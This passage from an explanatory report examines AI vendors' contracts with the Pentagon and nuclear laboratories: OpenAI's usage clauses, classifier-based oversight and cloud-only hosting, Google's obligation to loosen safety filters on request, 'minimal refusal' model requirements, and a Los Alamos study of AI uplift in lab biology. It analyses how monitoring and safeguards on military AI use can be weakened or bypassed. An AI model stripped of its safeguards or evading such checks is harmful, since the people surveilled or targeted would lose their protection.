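- use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities";
- use it for domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws.

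All of these limits depend on existing law or policy. The first ban, for example, doesn't apply where no rule requires a person to control a weapon. Anthropic wanted bans that would apply even where no law required them.

The clauses still go further than a plain "any lawful use" clause, because an official who ignored Pentagon policy would breach this contract even if they broke no law. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticized the drafting and asked what "unconstrained" means "and according to whom". Monitoring under even a few loose rules might count as constrained.

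### Which version of the law?

The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. OpenAI says this would not matter, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying that the company intended the phrase to mean the law as it stood when the contract was signed.

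The published clauses don't clearly hold the Pentagon to the law as it stood when the agreement was signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), an analysis published by the AI company Answer.AI, argues from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means lawful when the customer acts. On that reading, if Congress or the Pentagon later loosened a rule, the permitted uses would expand.

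The dates in the contract also help OpenAI less than they appear to. Only Directive 3000.09 is cited by the date of a particular version, and that citation is in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years in the names of the surveillance statutes, 1947 and 1978, are when Congress passed them, and it has amended both since. OpenAI may have a stronger, unpublished clause, but that would have been an obvious one to show its critics.

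### The March amendment

The agreement's original wording protected only "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), this left out location, web browsing and financial data that the government buys from data brokers, which collect and sell personal records. Those purchases had been central to Anthropic's objection.

After a public backlash, Altman asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to rework the contract. OpenAI published two more clauses on March 2. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". In the second, the Pentagon agrees that this ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

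The new language was a substantial concession by the Pentagon, which, according to Amodei, had asked Anthropic only days earlier to drop a clause on bulk data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". It may also show that the Pentagon was more willing to compromise after losing one supplier.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the amendment a "significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

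OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, named the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Excluding these agencies could prevent more surveillance than any of the other limits, but OpenAI published no contract language for the exclusion and said only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" it.

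The exclusion would not cover every analyst in the military. Mulligan had earlier said that the contract did not extend to intelligence work under Title 50 of the US Code, which governs much of what the spy agencies do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, explained that military operations generally come under Title 10 but can look very similar to Title 50 work. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told her that excluding Title 50 work would narrow the possible uses but "doesn't solve the problem".

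### Cloud, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It based this claim largely on three practical arrangements.

First, the model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI does not supply it for "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. Second, OpenAI operates the safety software around the model, including classifiers, which are programs that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Third, OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the Pentagon use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".

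If these work as described, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. But "in the loop" could mean anything from reading suspicious prompts to attending occasional meetings.

The cloud restriction also protects less against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that must keep fighting after it loses its data link, but while the link works, a model in a distant data center could choose the target and send the drone its coordinates. Preventing this would depend on the contract's ban, which applies only where some other rule requires human control.

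OpenAI says all three arrangements are part of the agreement, but none appears in the clauses it published. The contract document that The Intercept obtained, dated February 27, partly confirms the third. Biddle reported that OpenAI engineers will help government employees use the system and may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. This role is technical support, and it doesn't show that the engineers can inspect or stop what the military is doing. The government redacted the document's entire "System Oversight" section.

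The published text gives OpenAI grounds to object if the Pentagon breaks the limits on use, but no enforceable right to keep the model in the cloud, run the classifiers or have its researchers check anything. Those rights may be in the redacted pages.

It is also unclear what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon could cite the phrase "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite the "full discretion" it says it has over its safeguards. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, notes this tension and argues that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety software might restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the contract terms Anthropic wanted (Tillipman, 2026).

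That holds only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it. A stricter classifier might need the government's approval under Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, and the Pentagon could try to use the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about trained refusals against OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated it, "as with any contract". It has not published the termination clause, so outsiders can't tell how much notice it would have to give or whether it would have to keep the service running in the meantime.

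### One request under three wordings

Suppose the Pentagon buys a year of location records from a data broker, covering every phone in an American city. An analyst at a military command asks the model to work out where each phone's owner lives, works and worships. Jain says that US law currently lets the government buy such data and does not restrict analyzing it with AI in this way.

A plain "any lawful use" clause permits the analyst to go ahead. The model might still refuse, but the company would have no contractual grounds to object.

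Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would prohibit the request even though it is legal. The analyst's commanders would have to apply the ban themselves, because Anthropic could not see the prompt. They might disagree with Anthropic about what counts as "mass" surveillance, but surveillance of a whole city clearly would.

Under OpenAI's original wording, the Pentagon could argue that data anyone can buy is not "private information", or that its own rules already constrained the monitoring. The March amendment specifically mentions commercially acquired data, which makes both arguments much harder to make.

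The Pentagon might then argue from the words "consistent with applicable laws" that the amendment bans only surveillance that is already illegal. This reading is unconvincing because there would have been little point in mentioning purchased data if the ban did not cover legal purchases. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are more useful to the Pentagon, because an analyst searching the same records for foreign agents could say that any tracking of Americans was incidental.

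Small changes to the request alter the answer, as the most natural readings of each wording show:

| Request, using purchased location data | "Any lawful use" | Anthropic's ban | OpenAI, February 27 | OpenAI, March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace everyone in a US city | Allowed | Banned | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Trace one named American | Allowed if lawful | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Banned |
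| Search the city's records for foreign agents | Allowed if lawful | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

OpenAI's amended clause is stricter than Anthropic's ban in the second case because it applies even when the surveillance is not on a mass scale. OpenAI might also be able to detect a violation, which Anthropic could not. But a classifier would have difficulty detecting one if the analyst uploaded columns of numbers without explaining that they recorded Americans' movements.

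### "Safety theater"

Amodei attacked the deal in a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, and the memo soon leaked. He called the deal "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as “safety theater”*. TechRadar reported that he doubted OpenAI's claims about its "safety layer" and accused it of caring more about "placating employees" than about preventing abuse. He also described Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". Amodei lost some sympathy over the memo and apologized for it within a week, Fortune reported.

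Amodei was criticizing a competitor on the day he lost the government's business, but his doubts about the technology were reasonable. A model's input usually doesn't show where a dataset came from, whether the people in it are American, or whether an officer will review a target before anyone fires. A classifier given only the same text has the same problem. Amodei's word "theater" is probably close to the truth if OpenAI's staff can't read suspicious prompts on the classified network and ask about them, but it goes too far if they can.

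In its February 28 statement, before the memo leaked, OpenAI had criticized other companies for reducing their models' safeguards for national security work and relying mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the agreement does not permit bulk collection or analysis of Americans' data, according to a Verge article republished by TechYes.

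OpenAI said the Pentagon had made clear that it regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal. Tech Policy Press drew the opposite conclusion from Defense Secretary Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic. If the Pentagon thought such surveillance was always illegal, Anthropic's ban on it would not have restricted the Pentagon any further. The Pentagon may have objected only to a company setting the rule, but OpenAI was still relying heavily on an assurance that the Pentagon had refused to put in Anthropic's contract.

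Many OpenAI employees had signed the open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Much of the argument was about pages of the contract that only a few people had seen. Other staff members and independent analysts wanted outside lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned employees.

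Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that AI companies had let the administration "play them off against one another". OpenAI said it had tried to calm the dispute. It opposed the supply chain risk designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Altman conceded that the Friday announcement was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

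In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) was more worried about "regulation by contract" than about either company, and described the approach as flexible but "profoundly inadequate". Under it, the rules for military AI depend on what each supplier negotiates, and the public learns about them if the supplier chooses to publish an excerpt.

### The agreement since March

Axios reported that the two sides had not formally signed the amendment when OpenAI published it. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle that the company's "signed agreement" prohibited mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. He did not provide the full contract, and his summary left out the conditions attached to the published clauses on weapons and automated decisions.

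A document the Pentagon released in The Intercept's lawsuit, labeled version P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded P00003. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement three weeks later that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards for national security work.

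Evans said the document was an earlier draft and that OpenAI had rejected the language. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active OpenAI contract.

The denials may well be true, but Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. The February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, and the government redacted everything under it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. She was also troubled that private companies had any power over wartime decisions that she considers the state's responsibility, whether by recommending targets or by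 restricting the military.

Adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in August did not test these terms much. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the models on that platform for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), and an OpenAI official suggested uses such as disaster planning and supply paperwork. The more contentious uses would be on the classified networks.

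On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements covering those networks with OpenAI and several other companies. It described the permitted purpose for all of them as "lawful operational use" and did not mention OpenAI's red lines or the March amendment, according to the announcement as reposted by Campfyre.

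## Google, xAI and the move to several suppliers

Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. By May 1, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other companies to put their technology on those networks. Of these, only OpenAI has published clauses from its contract. Most of what is publicly known about the other companies' terms comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

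### xAI signs first

xAI reached its agreement by February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum. An unnamed defense official confirmed the deal to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Axios had already reported that xAI accepted "all lawful use". xAI did not comment.

The press reports mention no exceptions to that clause and no right for xAI to object to a particular use. They also don't specify whether xAI must change Grok's safety settings when the Pentagon asks. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman telling OpenAI's staff in early March that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively say, "We'll do whatever you want." Altman was guessing, but xAI did show more interest in weapons work than OpenAI. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), both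 companies bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, but OpenAI offered only to turn voice commands into digital instructions.

The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time. On February 23, the New York Times reported that Google was "close" to a classified deal and OpenAI was "not close", although the official who spoke to Axios disputed that Google was much further along. OpenAI signed four days later, and Google signed two months after that. Even well-placed anonymous sources can be wrong about a negotiation, so their claims about the contracts also warrant caution.

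### What Google agreed to

Google amended its Pentagon contract on April 27 to make Gemini available on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) gives the original contract's value as $200 million, so it is presumably the 2025 prototype agreement.

The Information published the main terms the next day, citing one person familiar with the matter. As CGTN (2026) relayed them:

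- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The two sides agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic surveillance on a mass scale or autonomous weapons (choosing targets counts as such a use) "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google gets no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

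A separate unnamed source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

The second term is broader than OpenAI's published weapons clause because it mentions target selection, but it is much weaker. Contracts normally impose a duty with "shall not", and experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google's wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The Pentagon would also decide what oversight is "appropriate", a word its own directive on autonomous weapons uses without defining. The oversight phrase may also apply to both halves of the sentence, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable as long as a person supervised it.

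The ban on vetoes covers only lawful decisions, so Google might have grounds to object to an illegal use if it found out about one.

Google's duty to adjust safety settings is the most far-reaching term. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that if Google's safeguards stop the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove them. Under President Trump's June memorandum, Google might also need the government's approval for material changes of its own, which could let the Pentagon block stricter filters as well as demand looser ones.

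It is less clear whether the duty extends beyond filters to the model's training. Filters are separate software, which Google can loosen without changing the model. Refusals that come from Gemini's training are harder to remove, because Google would have to train a different version. A spokesperson said Google was providing "API access to our commercial models", which lets other software send requests to them. That suggests Google is not building a special model for classified work, but the duty might still require one if the Pentagon asked.

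Anthropic's ban would forbid an analyst from using purchased phone records to trace everyone in an American city, and so would OpenAI's amended contract on its most natural reading. Google's reported terms would let the analyst go ahead if the law allowed it, and if a filter blocked the request, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the filter.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that, on the available evidence, Google's agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock agreed that Google's deal was more permissive but cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine the parts the company published.

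Google defended the deal by pointing to ordinary uses. It told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that it helped with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and protecting critical infrastructure. It also said it remained committed to the consensus against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract, as reported, does not limit Gemini to such ordinary uses, though the Pentagon may well use it mostly for them.

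### Protests at Google

On the day Google signed, hundreds of its employees were urging chief executive Sundar Pichai in a letter to refuse. The letter warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). It had more than 580 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported. The employees argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on an isolated network, which would leave "trust us" as the only safeguard.

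A court found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, which supports them on this point. Google said its service might run on its own infrastructure, but owning the machines on a classified network does not entitle a company's staff to read the data that passes through them.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He described the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" and added, "Shameful."

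Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Nolan that management had never clearly told employees about the negotiations or the contract, and that some colleagues did not know about the letter. The researcher said the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May.

A similar protest succeeded in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that pledge from its website in February 2025. Employees have also lost bargaining power because layoffs have made technology jobs less secure. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed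 many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Google also had more at risk in 2026 than the one project it gave up in 2018, because the government had just tried to drive Anthropic out of federal work for refusing the same clause.

DeepMind staff in Britain then took a more formal route. In May, they asked Google to recognize two unions that would represent about 1,000 people in London, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. They wanted Google to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries, restore its old pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. One of the unions said 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted for the bid. Google replied that its DeepMind employees as a whole had not voted to unionize and that the process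 was at an early stage.

Google still turns down some military work. After an internal ethics review, it withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Google could withdraw because the contest would have required it to build something. Once Gemini is on a classified network under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's own programmers can use it to help with drone software without an ethics review at Google.

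### The eight companies

On the morning of May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later. The updated announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives "lawful operational use" as the purpose for all eight. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, the latter a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

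| Company | Main product | Classified deal first reported | Permitted use | Evidence for the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Grok | February 23 | "All lawful use" | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | February 27 | "All lawful purposes", with some limits | Clauses published by OpenAI |
| Google | Gemini | April 28 | "Any lawful government purpose" | Unnamed sources |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud computing | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | Pentagon announcement |
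| Nvidia | AI chips | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | Pentagon announcement |
| Reflection | Planned open-weight models | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | Pentagon announcement |

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of these companies were still settling the details of their contracts (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it was paying.

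Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the group included "open source" suppliers, which he called a new effort for the department. He probably meant Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, and Nvidia itself, which publishes models as well as making chips. Once the Pentagon had downloaded the weights of an open-weight model, the developer could not withdraw it or monitor its use, so this arrangement would give the government more control than any other available.

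In July, Warren pointed out that Reflection had not publicly released a model and asked why the Pentagon had chosen it. She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, and whether any had received narrower wording that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon promised its office staff a choice of models well before it offered that choice on classified networks. GenAI.mil, a platform for sensitive unclassified information, opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as its only model. War Department (2025) described Gemini as the first of several models on the platform. Hegseth emailed the workforce that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it" and use it immediately. DefenseScoop found in December that the rollout had been hasty, according to Fortune (2026).

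The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude, and the other models arrived later than planned. Grok was due in early 2026 under a deal announced in December, according to Grant's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*. ChatGPT was due in early July. The platform, which was meant to free the Pentagon from reliance on one company, had only one company's model for almost nine months, until Grok and ChatGPT were added on August 31.

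ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, offers chat, file handling and custom assistants for repetitive jobs such as travel forms. It launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. A person familiar with the work told Vincent that the newer model would follow soon. Grok comes through Starshield AI, a SpaceX brand for government customers. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by the Pentagon's own news service, that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion".

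The Pentagon has published several user counts:

| Date in 2026 | Users |
|---|---|
| May 1 | Over 1.3 million since launch |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million since launch |
| August 31 | Over 1.7 million since launch |
| September 24 | Over 2 million in one week |

The July figure comes from Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, the August figure from MeriTalk, and the last from Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Growth almost stopped over the summer, then picked up sharply after Grok and ChatGPT arrived. The new models may well have attracted people whom Gemini had not.

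Many people used the platform, but not heavily, at least in the early months. By May 1, 1.3 million people had sent "tens of millions" of prompts. That is about 15 to 75 each over nearly five months, or at most about one every two days. The Pentagon also claimed that the platform was cutting many tasks "from months to days", but gave no examples. Warren complained that the Pentagon was using the amount of use as its evidence of success.

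Some of the use is compulsory. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff who had not run a piece of work through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office". The official reasonably wanted them to learn, but such an order raises the user count whether or not the tool improves the work.

A second official was more critical. This person pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil has no API, so other programs cannot send it requests, and it does not work inside an email inbox. The official also said, "I can't build agents," although the Pentagon claimed in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The two may be using the word differently. The Pentagon may count a saved set of instructions for summarizing reports as an agent, while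 the official probably meant a program that can act in other systems. Adding more chatbots would not resolve these complaints, which concern the platform and its connections.

### Was it a mistake to rely on one model?

Michael argued for several suppliers on grounds separate from the quarrel with Anthropic. In September he told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the industry changed every month and that model might fall behind. He also claimed that military users of Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". Michael led the failed talks with Anthropic and had reason to praise its replacements, but it is plausible that different models suit different jobs.

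The move away from Claude is good evidence for his main point. In September, more than six months after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon still had about a tenth of its classified AI work to move, although it had reportedly finished moving Maven months earlier. A customer that needs half a year to leave a supplier is in a weak position when the supplier rejects its terms, and in February the Pentagon made up for that weakness with threats. If several models are already installed and approved, it can give the work to another company. That would be better for suppliers too, provided the Pentagon felt less need to punish the one that refused.

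Having more suppliers also strengthens the Pentagon's position in negotiations. OpenAI won its amendment on surveillance in early March, when the Pentagon was losing Claude and had only xAI as an alternative. When Google agreed to terms eight weeks later, the Pentagon had both OpenAI and xAI, and it apparently conceded less. Google may have asked for less, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Pentagon officials seem to have understood that more suppliers gave them leverage. Warren cited a New York Times report that they hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

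The Pentagon has less choice than the list of eight companies suggests. Four of them mainly sell computing power or chips, and Reflection had no public model, which leaves OpenAI, Google and xAI as the frontier developers. The Pentagon has to test every new version from each of them, so using three suppliers requires roughly three times as much testing as using one. Comparing the models' answers doesn't remove the need for testing, because all three are language models that can produce convincing falsehoods, and one is a weak check on another similar system.

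If every company accepts "any lawful use", they compete on speed, quality and price rather than on rules, and the law remains the only common limit on what the Pentagon does with their models. A company that keeps stricter safeguards may achieve little, because a user whose request ChatGPT refuses can try Grok. That is useful to the Pentagon for many legitimate requests, such as a medic's question about nerve agents, but it does not address concerns about surveillance that the law does not yet restrict.

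Michael says the free market and conversations with industry can deal with any harms (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Markets correct the faults that buyers notice and dislike. If Gemini gives poor summaries, the Pentagon can switch to ChatGPT. But the people whose phone records an analyst searches are not the customers, so they can't switch suppliers.

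His argument also counts against part of his policy. If the leading company changes every month, the Pentagon should want access to every company that might lead, including Anthropic. The Pentagon's own National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos when Michael announced his "diversity of supply" in May.

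## OpenAI and Anthropic at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Three national laboratories do most of the scientific work on US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos and Sandia, based in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. NNSA oversees all three. OpenAI and Anthropic began working with NNSA and its laboratories in 2024, about a year before the Pentagon's AI office signed its first agreements with the two companies.

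Both companies' work at the laboratories began with safety research. OpenAI then put a model on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at all three laboratories to use. Anthropic gave NNSA access to Claude so that government experts could test whether it could provide dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic and NNSA later built a tool to detect people asking for such information.

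### Ten beginners in a biology laboratory

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that they would study whether AI helps people do laboratory biology. Earlier tests had generally measured whether a chatbot could help someone write a plan. Carrying out the plan takes practical skill that people usually acquire over years, and lacking that skill is one of the main obstacles for an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. A research scientist at the laboratory said that measuring such dangers remained "largely unexplored" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024).

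OpenAI planned to test GPT-4o, which can process speech and images, with both experts and beginners (OpenAI, 2024). It expected that a beginner could point a camera at the equipment and ask for help. When Los Alamos tried this, volunteers found the voice and video distracting and mostly relied on the text. The model often told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers switched to o1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem step by step before answering), and gave it only text.

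*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the final experiment. Ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory took part. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with o1, and the other five could use only the internet. Each had to insert DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to make proinsulin (the substance the body turns into insulin), and prepare a sample for a machine that could detect it. The task was harmless, but some of the same techniques could help someone make a weapon. It took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

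| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Machine detected proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favor about one time in four. After the second attempt, the groups differed by one person. The researchers gave hints to people who were stuck, which may have helped the internet group more if its members got stuck more often.

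Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study, which had ten participants, was too small for statistically significant results, and say only that the results are consistent with AI raising people's skills. In July 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory had claimed more than a study this small can establish when it wrote that the findings showed ways AI can help novices carry out complex experiments (*The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, 2025).

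A later trial was better designed to answer the question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how 153 people with little or no experience spent eight weeks attempting five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Participants in the Los Alamos study complained that o1's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed their laboratory work. The researchers also noticed that the earlier model often made mistakes about particular pieces of equipment. They suggested that AI companies might make misuse harder by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory machines, although this would also inconvenience honest students.

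Studies like this are too slow to repeat for every new model. By the time the paper appeared in December 2025, Los Alamos was already running a newer OpenAI model on its supercomputer. The researchers recommended a few large experiments to find out exactly where AI helps, followed by cheaper simulated tests based on the findings.

Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget, and all four authors worked there. OpenAI provided the models and technical assistance, and got a realistic test of its product at little cost. The laboratory learned how to run such tests. It also published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI, including the imaginary red buttons, which suggests the laboratory had reasonable control over the results.

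### A model on a classified supercomputer

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos (OpenAI, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). OpenAI planned to install the model with Microsoft, then its preferred supplier of computing power. By August 28, Venado was running o3, a newer reasoning model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

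The Venado supercomputer dates from 2024 and has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. In August 2025 it was the 19th-fastest in the world. In its first year, scientists used it for research on subjects such as new materials, disease and the power grid. Los Alamos National Laboratory had said in January that it would move the machine to a classified network, and it did so before o3 went into service. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share it.

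o3 can run on Venado's chips only if its weights are there too, so OpenAI must have supplied a copy, either on a physical storage device or through an approved transfer into the classified network. In their announcements, OpenAI, Los Alamos and NNSA (2025) did not say which method was used, who can copy the weights, how the laboratory protects them, or whether OpenAI's safety software runs alongside the model.

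OpenAI presented cloud-only hosting as an important protection in its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, but it had already put a model on a government-owned, contractor-run machine at Los Alamos. The laboratory is probably a safer place for the model's weights than a drone, but OpenAI has less control over the Los Alamos system than it claims to have over the Pentagon's.

### What scientists may use it for

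Most of the uses OpenAI described in January 2025 were peaceful, including treating disease, protecting the power grid, spotting biological and cyber threats, and studying basic physics. OpenAI also agreed to support the laboratories' nuclear security program, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons.

The August announcements were more explicitly about national security. Los Alamos said Venado would be used to study how plutonium ages and to ensure effective safeguards against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then the acting head of NNSA, said the agency was already using its most powerful computers to help AI analyze diagnostic data and improve the design of experiments. Vox, which sent a reporter to Los Alamos, said ChatGPT was running on the supercomputers that process data from nuclear weapons testing.

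None of these descriptions mentions designing a new warhead, but such design would be hard to separate from the work they do mention. Warheads contain plutonium, and research on how it ages can help scientists decide whether an old weapon still works or how to build its replacement. OpenAI's general policies in 2025 prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons. The company may have made an exception for the laboratories, or it may not consider maintaining existing warheads to be developing weapons.

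OpenAI also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for the nuclear work and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. If those researchers approve individual projects, OpenAI has far more say at Los Alamos than Anthropic had over the Pentagon's use of Claude. But the review may have been only an initial discussion of suitable subjects, and neither Los Alamos nor NNSA mentioned it in August.

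Thirteen months after OpenAI advertised its review, the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking "an approval role" in military operations and treated this as evidence that the company was a security threat. The situations differ because an officer facing a missile cannot wait a week for an answer, as a physicist can. Still, OpenAI's announcement shows that a supplier could publicly claim some role in reviewing sensitive government work without causing a dispute.

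### What Los Alamos and OpenAI gained

Los Alamos credits Venado with "remarkable scientific breakthroughs" in its first year, but OpenAI's model was not yet running on it then. The laboratory says scientists at the national laboratories regularly use OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, but it gives no measure of how well they work. When OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy in December 2025, it described the Venado deployment but gave no scientific results from it (OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025)).

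The lack of published results is weak evidence that o3 is not useful, because scientists would have to keep many of the results secret. Vox reported that AI tools were already changing how people at Los Alamos do research. It also found little of the fear of catastrophe common in discussions of AI elsewhere. Vox's reporting is more persuasive than a press release, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to o3 rather than the laboratory's many other AI tools.

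The laboratories benefit most clearly from being able to use the model on classified information, which their scientists could never send to a commercial chatbot. OpenAI gained a prestigious customer and, on unclassified work, could learn from unusually demanding users. At one event across nine laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists tried AI models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback for future systems. OpenAI would learn much less from classified work on Venado unless its own cleared staff could see it, and even they could not take classified information back to the company.

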